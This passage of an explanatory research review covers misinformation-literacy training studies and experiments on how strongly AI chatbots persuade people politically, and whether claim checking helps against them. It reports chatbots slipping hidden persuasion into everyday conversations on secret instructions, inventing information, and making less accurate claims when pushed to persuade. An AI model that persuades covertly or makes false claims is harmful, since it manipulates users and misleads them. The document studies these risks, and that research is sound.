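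The researchers tested students before the lessons in December 2023 and again in April 2024. Students rated the reliability of tweets and of Facebook posts, which included text and a picture that students could look up. They also reported whether they had used aids such as Google or a reverse image search.

Neither lesson brought a significant benefit. Workshop students improved 0.31 standard deviations more than the control group on a true post that was hard to check, but this narrowly missed significance (*p* = .056). On a false post, there was almost no difference. The share of students who reported using digital tools went from 12% before the lesson to 13% three months later in the workshop group, and from 14% to 15% in the control group.

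The low figures extend beyond one school. According to Nygren and Efimova, only 15% of 4,157 Swedish adults and university students used digital tools when they rated the same posts in a national survey. By contrast, earlier studies usually found that more than half of participants used them immediately after the workshop.

Nygren and Efimova did not test students right after the workshop, so nobody knows whether checking fell from over 50% to 13% within three months. These students may never have reached 50%, and some may have learned very little in half an hour. One short lesson left no visible habit in this study, but the results cannot show how much of the problem was decay.

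The comparison between the groups was also imperfect. The school's administration assigned classes to the lessons, and the researchers could not fully control the random selection. The control group had only 79 students, and 49% of them were in their final year, compared with 28% of the students who played the game. Between the two tests, some classes had lessons on misinformation in ordinary subjects, but these lessons did not produce significant benefits of their own.

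Nygren and Efimova planned for 1,000 students, enough to detect an effect of about 0.33. They had fewer than half that number, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement. For the false post, the results are compatible with a benefit of up to about 0.40 standard deviations, and also with some harm. The results on tool use are much firmer, because even a study this small would have detected it if half of the workshop students were still using the tools.

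### Longer courses in Canada and India

A more encouraging result comes from CTRL-F, a Canadian school programme that teaches lateral reading. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, by Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, reports on 2,278 students who took the programme. As in the college civics course, the researchers identified students' strategies from their written explanations.

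*The Evidence*, a summary by CIVIX, which runs the programme, reports that students read laterally 11% of the time before the course and 59% a week after it. Before the course, one student trusted the American College of Pediatricians partly because its website had contact details and few advertisements. Afterwards, the same student looked up an anti-vaccine group on Wikipedia and learned about its record of spreading misinformation.

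Brodsky and colleagues found that the gains had held up among the 994 students who took another test about six weeks after the course. Looking up an organisation on Wikipedia was among the habits that improved most, according to CIVIX's press release, *New Canadian CTRL-F program significantly boosts students' ability to spot misinformation*. This simple step works the same way for most organisations, which may make it easier to retain than a list of manipulation techniques.

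The 994 students were fewer than half of those who took the course, and teachers who found time for a third test may also have taught the material more thoroughly. The test a week after the course may have acted as a booster, and it came too late to detect any rapid early loss like the one that followed the climate text. The result therefore shows that lateral reading was stable from about one week to six weeks after the course. That is still a considerable success, because 59% is a high rate to remain after a week.

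The longest follow-up of a substantial course is *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025), a study in Bihar, India's poorest state. It randomly assigned 583 villages to one of two after-school courses, with more than 13,500 students in all. One course covered health misinformation, and the other taught conversational English. Each had four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, and students in the misinformation course had homework between sessions.

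In the weeks after the course, students who had learned about misinformation were better at telling true health stories from false ones, by 0.32 standard deviations. Researchers telephoned a random sample of 2,059 students four months after the course and found an advantage of 0.26, a difference small enough to be chance. On stories about the 2024 Indian election, which the course had not covered, the advantage was 0.31.

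These students had six hours of teaching, compared with about half an hour for the game or the workshop in Sweden. The sessions were spaced out, and each began with a review of earlier material. Students also took summaries home, and four months later their parents were also better at judging health stories. Families may have discussed the lessons, which would have given students extra practice. Amar and colleagues estimate the full cost at $4.84 per student.

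The course differed from the others in too many ways to show which feature made its effects last. It was also an unusual opportunity in a place where many schools lack basic materials, and students received a government certificate for completing it. A similar course might have less effect on teenagers who have many other lessons and activities.

Most of the students in Bihar could not have checked stories online, since only 19% used the internet. They learned to think about who was making a claim, notice emotional language and ask suitable people, such as community health workers. The lasting skill was therefore judging stories, and the follow-up did not test whether students would look anything up.

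### Forgetting a skill and no longer using it

People who do well on a delayed test have not forgotten the skill, but people who do badly may have forgotten it, stopped using it or never learned it. The follow-ups also differ in which kind of loss, forgetting or disuse, they could have detected.

| Study | Last test | What it measured | Kind of loss it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maertens and colleagues | 29 days | Judgements on request and a quiz about the lesson | Forgetting |
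| Orosz and colleagues | 4 weeks | Judgements on request | Mostly forgetting |
| Foot-Seymour and Wiseheart | 35 days | Recall of four categories and their use in written answers | Both |
| Brodsky and colleagues, Canada | About 6 weeks | Lateral reading in a school exercise | Both, but only when asked to evaluate |
| Nygren and Efimova | About 3 months | Judgements and reported use of tools | Mostly ceasing to use |
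| Amar and colleagues | About 4 months | Judgements on request | Mostly forgetting |

The Ontario trial gives a little direct evidence that pupils can remember what they were taught without using it. Pupils with weekly lessons recalled more of the four categories than they applied when they judged the websites a few minutes later. Foot-Seymour and Wiseheart could not say why. Pupils may have reasonably thought that two good reasons were enough, or their teachers may not have stressed that they should use all four categories.

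In Bihar, by contrast, students who had taken the course were better at judging stories, even though they did no better than the others on questions about media bias and psychological biases, which a lesson at least two months earlier had covered. People can evidently forget the content of a lesson and keep the skill. A quiz about the lesson, like the one Maertens and colleagues used, can therefore miss part of what people have retained.

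Before they took the CTRL-F course, Canadian students already said they preferred some lateral reading strategies, but they rarely used them. The course narrowed this gap, but the exercise still asked students to evaluate something. None of these studies recorded what people did months later when they came across a claim in their own time.

Researchers could test whether former students have forgotten how to check a web page or have only stopped doing it. Six months after the training, they would show all the students the same unfamiliar page, ask half only for their opinion of it, and tell the other half to check it first. If neither half checked competently, the students would need another lesson. If only the second half did, the students would still have the skill but would need a cue or a reason to use it.

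## How strongly conversational AI persuades, and by what means

How much protection the resident needs depends on how strongly a chatbot can persuade her. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared the persuasiveness of chatbots with that of campaign advertising in experiments with 19,145 Americans.

### Chatbots and campaign videos

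In an August 2025 experiment, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Others chatted with one of four models released that year (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4), which argued for the same policy. Compared with a control group, the video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by about 20.

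The chatbots that argued against raising the minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a video. This comparison is weaker because the video failed to play, so Chen and colleagues used its effect from an earlier experiment. They reweighted that result to fit the new participants, which lowered it from 9.7 points to 5.9.

The chatbot could also say much more than a short video can. In the median chat, it wrote 614 words over seven turns, while a one-minute video fits perhaps 150. A campaign could use these results to choose between adverts and chatbots, if it could get people to chat. But the results don't show that AI argues better than a person given as much time and as many words.

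The figures also look larger than the attitude changes in most other studies because they count people who switched to agreeing. Someone who was already close to agreeing can switch after only a small change in attitude. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured the effect of a single AI conversation about a universal basic income both ways. The conversation moved people by about half a point on a five-point scale, or roughly 12 points out of 100, but the share of people who agreed with the chatbot's position rose by 21 percentage points.

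Chen and colleagues ran their second experiment in November 2025, and this time the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view. The effects ranged from 11.8 percentage points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Chatbots and human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders on more even terms. British participants discussed a policy by text message for about 14 minutes, without knowing whether their partner was a person or a model. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

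Ordinary crowd workers moved their partners by 4.7 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm moved theirs by 6.9 points, the top performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and the debaters by 8.3. The AI systems averaged about 14 points, more than the estimated effect of any individual crowd worker or debater.

The models still had an advantage in speed and length, producing 294 words in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which some models had to write at human length and speed. They also invited 43 of the debaters back for eight hours of coaching, during which the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

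Models limited to human length and speed were about as persuasive as coached elite debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Models without those limits beat both by about 4 points, so their advantage came from writing more and faster.

These results apply to text conversations between strangers. A friend or family doctor may be much more persuasive than a stranger.

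AI can also change what people do. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, increased it by 21.3 pence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models tried to get people to sign real British petitions, and their effects on attitudes did not predict their effects on behaviour.

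### What makes a model more persuasive

The most detailed evidence on how conversational AI persuades comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The experiments varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the listener. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted people's views by an average of 9.4 points.

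| What changed | Extra attitude change (points) | Effect before the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Reward model picks the replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model picks the replies, companies' own models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
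| Information about the listener | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Larger models, as measured by the amount of computation used in their initial training, were clearly more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same further training. Among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, size made no reliable difference.

Further training can matter more for persuasiveness than a tenfold increase in model size. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably equally large, yet the newer one was considerably more persuasive. OpenAI does not publish its training methods, so nobody outside the company can say which change was responsible.

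The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Their most successful method used a reward model, a second program trained on past conversations to predict which replies would persuade best. The chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one the reward model rated highest. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024 that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An organisation therefore doesn't need a frontier company's resources to build a persuasive chatbot.

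Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made them almost no more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite from an experiment with 835 Americans. Training a small model on persuasive arguments made it more persuasive (*d* = 0.30), but further training on pairs of better and worse arguments did not (*d* = 0.03). Participants in this experiment read texts rather than chatting, and the training data were different, so the best way to train a model to persuade remains unsettled.

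### Many claims, some of them false

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared eight persuasion strategies and found that supplying facts and evidence was the most effective. Appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which campaigners draw out people's own experiences, were both less effective than a bare instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more attitude change, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions.

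Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared humans with AI. Their models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Slowing the models also lowered participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were, much more than it lowered their ratings of how understood they felt.

It is less certain that the claims themselves persuade people, because the speed limit changed message length, conversation pace and the number of claims at once. The pattern also has several possible explanations. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a listener finds convincing, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

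Chen and colleagues gave models the same instruction to supply facts and found no benefit on average. In their second experiment, the instruction increased the persuasive effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, but reduced that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Conversations in which the model suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, were more persuasive, but models may make such suggestions to people who are already changing their minds. Dense factual argument evidently works for many models, but not for all of them.

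Instructing models to supply facts tends to make their claims less accurate. Across the British experiments with 19 models, 81% of their claims were accurate. The instruction lowered accuracy from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, from early 2025, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They also found no sign that false claims gave a model an advantage after controlling for the total number of claims.

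Claim checking offers only partial protection. It can expose false claims, but the resident can't rely on a feeling that something is wrong. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims was almost uncorrelated with whether people thought their conversation partner had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). Even if she caught every falsehood, a one-sided selection of true claims could still persuade her.

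### Tests of newer models

Companies release models faster than researchers can test them on people. The newest model in these experiments is Claude Sonnet 5, from 2026, which Velez and colleagues tested alongside DeepSeek V3.2, from late 2025. In a single conversation with each online panel member, Claude moved opinions on a basic income by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek by 0.56. Both effects are large for political persuasion.

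Automated tests cover more recent systems. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, October 2026) applied nine published methods of testing persuasion to 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026. The methods replace human listeners with other models or an automatic score. In one, the model tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat, and in another it plays a con artist seeking donations.

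The methods barely agreed on which models were most persuasive. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.25, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and seven different models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. This is partly because some models refuse manipulative tasks, which counts as a failure to persuade. A low score can therefore reflect good safeguards rather than weak ability, and the same model might score very differently if someone removed them.

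### What personalisation adds

A chatbot can personalise its arguments in two ways. It can tailor them to a profile of the listener, such as their age, education and political party, which is the use of personal data that people often worry about. It can also reply to what the listener has just said, which requires no stored data.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* estimates that using information about each person added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. In the simplest version, the model received the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it. More elaborate versions used nine further details, such as age, gender and party, to train the model or choose its replies. No version added more than one point.

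*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to find a much larger benefit. In the experiment, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, a model from 2023, for ten minutes. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. In the study's most often cited result, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time.

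The 64.4% figure leaves out cases in which the human and the AI were equally persuasive. It comes from an odds ratio. The odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent were 1.81 times as high with the personalised GPT-4 as with a human who had no profile, and 1.81 ÷ (1 + 1.81) = 64.4%. This comparison combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 a profile.

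Comparing GPT-4 with and without the profile isolates the profile's effect. The original paper reported a significant difference (*p* = .04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error that September, changing the value to *p* = .07. The profile raised the odds of agreement by an estimated 49%, with an interval from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase, which is compatible with no benefit or a very large one.

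Studies of written messages have had mixed results. In 2024, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reported that ChatGPT could write effective messages for people with particular personality traits or moral values. But Dalmiere and colleagues found that texts personalised by GPT-4 changed participants' attitudes no more than neutral texts did.

The British estimate deserves the most weight because it comes from a far larger sample and compares models with and without a profile. It suggests that profiles add a little to a conversation that is already persuasive. Profiles built from months of private chats might add more, but none of these experiments tested that.

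Replying to the listener probably matters more. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points further. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. The conversations also contained more material, so good replies don't account for all of the difference.

A profile might show that the resident is 34 and rents her flat. If she mentions that her street already has no parking, she reveals the objection the chatbot has to answer, even if her profile is kept private.

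### Why people argue back less

The way people treat a chatbot can also make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view. The groups differed only in whether they believed they were talking to a person or an AI.

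People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less, using "but" and "however" less often and giving fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. This is probably because people who answer an objection have to think of another argument for their existing belief, which strengthens it.

Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing another person's mind but see little point in trying to change an AI's because they think its position is fixed. Three further results support this explanation. Participants argued more, and the AI lost some of its advantage, when the researchers told them it could change its position or gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message they could not answer.

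The effect may be smaller in politics, where people have more at stake than in choosing an exercise routine. Salvi and colleagues found that people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. But this was a correlation, and some people may have guessed they were debating an AI because its arguments were good.

A weaker tendency to argue back is also unlikely to explain the whole gap in persuasiveness between AI and human experts, since Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a human. But the AI's long, fast messages may have left people too little time to think of counterarguments.

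Lessons about web pages didn't need to address this problem, because web pages don't reply to their readers. Teaching people to argue with chatbots would be a doubtful remedy, because arguing strengthens a person's existing view whether or not it is correct, whereas checking brings in new information.

### How long the change lasts

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* still showed between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in their attitudes. If the effect kept fading by the same proportion each month, half of it would be gone after about three weeks and almost none would remain after ten months.

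Hackenburg and colleagues found that a small part of the AI's effect remained after several months. In September 2026, they recontacted people five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Persuasion by AI thus seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly, although the two follow-ups involved different models and issues.

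The effect of training also fades. The climate text that Maertens and colleagues tested kept 38% of its effect after 29 days, almost the same share as the conversations with GPT-4o. But timing favours the persuader, because a chatbot can make its case the day before an election. The resident could also return to the chatbot many times, and each conversation might renew the effect.

### Paid conversations and ordinary use

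Most of these studies paid people to discuss a political topic and asked for their opinion immediately afterwards. In ordinary life, people may never raise the topic, or may leave after one reply. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuasive ability may therefore be hard to turn into real influence.

Velez and colleagues ran the best test of this argument so far, a field experiment. They built a general-purpose chatbot on Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they gave some people's chatbots a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

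Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations (interval 0 to 0.069). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical ballot on a monthly payment of $1,500, the difference was between 1 and 21 percentage points.

One reason is that the hidden persuader rarely had an opportunity to bring up a basic income. It mentioned one in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics halfway through the study to create more opportunities.

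The rarity of the hidden arguments does not fully explain their small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received them, the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot usually made a brief remark in a conversation about something else. Its sentences about a basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition.

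Users of the chatbot with a hidden slant were slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it. People recognised open attempts to persuade them far more easily, but these still changed their minds.

The resident's situation is closer to the open conversation, because she raises zoning herself and the chatbot can argue in every reply. Political conversations are a small part of AI use. In the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 6% touched on politics or social issues of any kind. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so even a small share is a large number of conversations.

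Survey experiments could also understate the danger. Their participants meet an unfamiliar chatbot once, while a real user may have relied on the same one for months and come to trust it. The field experiment only partly tested this, because its participants had used their chatbot for just four weeks and knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. A company willing to risk discovery could also push users much harder than the experiment did. The hidden instruction deliberately allowed at most one mention of a basic income in a relevant session, and nobody had trained the models to persuade.

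## Whether source checking carries over to a conversation with AI

No published experiment seems to have taught people lateral reading or claim checking and then measured how much a persuasive AI changed their attitudes. Orchinik and Rand came closest, but they warned participants about the AI rather than teaching them to check claims. Trials that did teach checking, including the German one, tested people on news and websites. So nobody knows whether the resident's training would weaken her chatbot's effect, and the available evidence is indirect.

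The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could follow Orchinik and Rand's design but replace the warning with a lesson given a week earlier, let participants keep a browser open, and record which sites they visited. They would also have to give participants plenty of time to check claims. Chen and colleagues moved participants on automatically after 500 seconds in the chat, so even a well-trained person could have looked up only a handful of claims.

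Until somebody runs that experiment, we can ask whether the conditions that make source checking work on the web also hold in a conversation. Lateral reading works best when a source has a reputation to look up, makes only a few claims and is easy to leave. It also needs sources independent of the one being checked, and it only catches faults those sources can expose, such as false claims.

### Looking up a chatbot's reputation

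People can quickly find out who is behind the American College of Pediatricians because others have written about the group. A search for a chatbot, however, usually turns up the company that made the model and little about any instructions that a campaign or developer has added. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the same two models powered both the slanted and the unmodified chatbots, so looking up either model would have given users the same information whichever version they were using.

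Conversations are also private and differ from user to user, so fact checkers have no shared page to review. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes, so outside observers could detect it. If these observers tested chatbots and published the results, users could look up a chatbot's reputation. They would need to repeat the tests often, because an operator can change a hidden instruction in minutes.

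A chatbot's individual claims may still have sources that a user can check, but the chatbot does not always name them. In a sample conversation that Chen and colleagues published, a participant worried about the cost of lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants. The chatbot answered that "studies show" such policies boost state economies and mentioned gains in California and Texas, but it did not name a study. The participant could have searched for research on the policy, but could not have checked whether the chatbot had described any particular study fairly.

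Links solve this problem only if people open them. In interviews for CNTI's report *Where Information Comes From*, some chatbot users took the presence of cited and linked sources as an assurance of accuracy. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people were less likely to verify an AI-generated answer when its sources were highly credible.

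Trusting a respected source is usually sensible, and it is much of what lateral reading teaches. This trust misleads people when a chatbot attributes a claim to a respected source that doesn't support it. Tracing the claim back to its original context, the last of Caulfield's four moves, is then the most useful of them, but it takes longer than looking up an organisation on Wikipedia.

### How long it takes to check a conversation

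In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the median chatbot wrote 757 words and the median participant wrote 68. Suppose that the chatbot made one checkable claim per 30 words and that each check takes one minute. Both figures are assumptions, not measurements from the experiment. They imply:

757 words ÷ 30 words per claim ≈ 25 claims

25 claims × 1 minute ≈ 25 minutes of checking

The chat itself could last 8 minutes and 20 seconds at most, so checking it all would take about three times as long.

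The assumed number of claims may be somewhat high. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that argue against conspiracy theories, reports that the standard chatbot made about 26 claims in 1,226 words, or one per 47 words. At that rate, 757 words would contain 16 claims, and checking them would still take nearly twice as long as the chat. A version instructed to be as short as possible while still persuading wrote 52% fewer words but made only a third fewer claims, or one per 33 words. Shorter answers therefore save less checking than their length suggests.

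The result depends even more on the conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, the median chatbot wrote only 281 words.

| Conversation | Chatbot's words (median) | Minutes of checking at one claim per 30 words | Minutes at one claim per 47 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden remarks about a basic income, Velez and colleagues | 54 | 2 | 1 |
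| Earlier study of political chats | 281 | 9 | 6 |
| Second experiment by Chen and colleagues, all models | 757 | 25 | 16 |
| GPT-5 in the same experiment | 1,096 | 37 | 23 |

The hidden remarks would take hardly any time to check, but they also changed people's opinions very little. By contrast, filling a conversation with factual claims is one of the main ways AI changes attitudes, according to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, so the chatbots whose claims take longest to check may often be the most persuasive.

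One minute per claim is a rough average at best. The resident could confirm the year of a zoning reform in seconds but might need half an hour to find out whether it lowered rents.

She does not need to check everything, however. If a share *f* of the claims is false and she checks *n* of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*

In the most persuasive set-ups of the British experiments with 19 models, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. At that rate, a reader who checked three claims would have a 66% chance of finding at least one inaccuracy, and a reader who checked five would have an 83% chance. At the average inaccuracy rate across those experiments, 19%, the chances would be 47% and 65%. These figures assume that every check gives the right verdict, which is optimistic.

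Five minutes of checking could therefore give the resident good reason to distrust the chatbot. She would still have to discount the twenty or so claims she had not checked, which people may find hard. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, people who recognised a chatbot's bias changed their opinions about as much as those who didn't.

### Whether people leave the chat to check

Opening a new tab to check a claim is as easy during a chat as on a web page. To measure how often people do this, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and it was wrong half the time. Participants could click a button to search the web, and a browser extension logged the sites they visited.

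Most people either always checked or never did. Eighty-two participants visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions, while 63 never did. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Checking was more common among people who trusted chatbots less and among those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot.

People who wait for an answer to look suspicious will miss many errors. A routine such as SIFT is worth teaching because people who follow it investigate even when nothing seems wrong. But people who already trust chatbots need the routine most, and they may see little reason to adopt it.

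People are probably less likely to check sources in everyday use than in this experiment. The participants had a search button in front of them, earned a small bonus for accuracy and knew that the extension was recording their visits.

The chatbot's tone may matter too. Half the participants saw a warm version of the chatbot, with emojis and compliments. They checked about as often as the others, but their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were roughly twice as high. The difference was smaller and not significant when Yazan and colleagues included the correct answers.

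The people CNTI interviewed tended to verify an answer when it contradicted their assumptions or when the stakes were high. A chatbot arguing against the resident's view will contradict her assumptions at first. As it persuades her, its claims will seem more plausible and she will have less reason to check them.

### An optional button and a required one

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a chatbot's design can prompt people to check its answers. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one question from a list and received a false answer, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

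*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly varied how conversational an AI assistant was and what sort of check it offered. One group had no check, and a second saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, and a fourth had a similar button but could ignore it. Nearly half of the people with the optional button used it. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button.

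Some of these results come from randomised comparisons and others do not:

- **Randomised.** People who talked to the more conversational assistant found its false answers more credible. Chance decided who saw the icon, so its failure is also a fair test of what an icon does. The same goes for comparing everyone who had to click with everyone who had no check.
- **Self-selected.** People with the optional button decided for themselves whether to click. Those who did may have been more doubtful from the start, so their lower trust doesn't show how much the check itself changed their minds.

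A fair test of an optional checking button compares everyone who had the button, including those who ignored it, with everyone who had no check. If using the button lowers trust by 10 points and half of the people use it, offering it lowers average trust by only 5 points. In the same way, teaching people a checking habit has a smaller average effect if some of them don't use it.

The experiment also made checking unusually easy and useful. One click led to a website the researchers had built for checking answers, and because every answer was false, any loss of trust counted as an improvement. A campaign that wants to change the resident's mind has no reason to give her a button like that. She would have to decide to check, think of a search and judge the results herself.

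Reminders may not get people to start checking AI answers. Knor and colleagues varied several features of AI-generated search answers in one experiment, and cues to verify did not make people more likely to do so. Those who did verify tended to doubt the answer already.

### When a search confirms a false claim

Once the resident leaves the chat, she needs to find sources that are independent of it. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023, *Nature*) showed in five experiments that such searches can mislead people. Americans judged whether popular news articles were true, in most cases within three days of publication. Professional fact checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict served as the correct answer.

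In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged a random half of the participants to search online before rating articles. This raised the share of false or misleading articles that people rated as true by 5.7 percentage points, an increase of 19%. In the second, people rated an article, searched online and then rated it again. Of those who had first rated a false article as false, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had first rated it as true changed their answer to false.

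New participants who judged the same articles three to six months after publication were still 18% more likely to believe a false one after searching, although Aslett and colleagues had expected that the problem might disappear once fact checks had time to appear. For articles about COVID-19, the increase was 20%.

The likely explanation is a *data void*, a topic on which a search engine returns little reliable material. Unreliable outlets copy each other's stories and distinctive phrases, so a reader may mistake several matching pages for independent confirmation. In the fifth experiment, which recorded people's Google results, the harm was concentrated among people whose searches returned lower-quality sources.

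Three of the experiments asked the same people twice and had no group that answered twice without searching, so part of the change could have come from people reconsidering their answers. The other two compared randomly assigned groups. More importantly, participants were told to search but not taught how. Many probably looked for more about the story, whereas a lateral reader would also look up the outlet. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against telling people to do their own research than against teaching lateral reading.

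Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, but *Query Smarter, Trust Better* includes a new analysis of 765 queries from the fifth experiment. People who recognised that an article was false made more queries than those who believed it (1.82 on average, against 1.53), and their queries shared fewer words with its headline. The paper's conclusion that how people search matters more than whether they search goes beyond the evidence, because the analysis left out everyone who had not searched.

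The same paper reports a new experiment in which 200 people searched for information about a fresh misleading article. Of those given no tips, 60% identified the article as misleading, compared with 78% of those advised to read all the search results before writing a query and 51% of those advised to make several queries. With about 40 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. In the planned test, none of the tips significantly improved the quality of the search results.

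Other studies suggest that the effect of searching depends on the material. In *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023), searching helped students accept true stories they had doubted. The share who correctly rejected false stories fell from 96% to 80%, though not significantly. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports a more encouraging result from 104 people who watched misleading videos and then searched the internet. Their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

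More searching does not guarantee better conclusions either. In *Seek and You Shall Find*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) had 170 people look up a medical question, such as whether probiotics help with eczema. Half saw tips that encouraged better queries and lateral reading. Those who saw the tips made 75% more queries and viewed twice as many results, but 73% of people in each group reached the right answer. The study could have missed a modest benefit, and the tips seemed to help somewhat with the harder questions.

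The resident will start her searches with words the chatbot gave her. Zoning has been covered by a great deal of good journalism and research, so she is unlikely to encounter a data void if she searches for the effect of zoning reform on rents. The risk is greater if she pastes in a phrase the chatbot's owner coined or searches for a claim about one small city. Putting the question in her own words is a sensible precaution, although the evidence for it is mostly correlational.

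### When every claim is true

Suppose ten cities have relaxed their zoning rules. Rents later fell in three of them compared with similar cities, but not in the other seven. The chatbot describes only the three successes, accurately and with links to sound newspaper reports. The resident checks all three claims and finds that they are true. These numbers are invented, but the problem is realistic.

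Her checking has now made the chatbot more persuasive, because it has given her a good reason to trust it. If somebody had picked three of the ten cities at random, the chance of getting all three successes would have been

3/10 × 2/9 × 1/8 = 1/120

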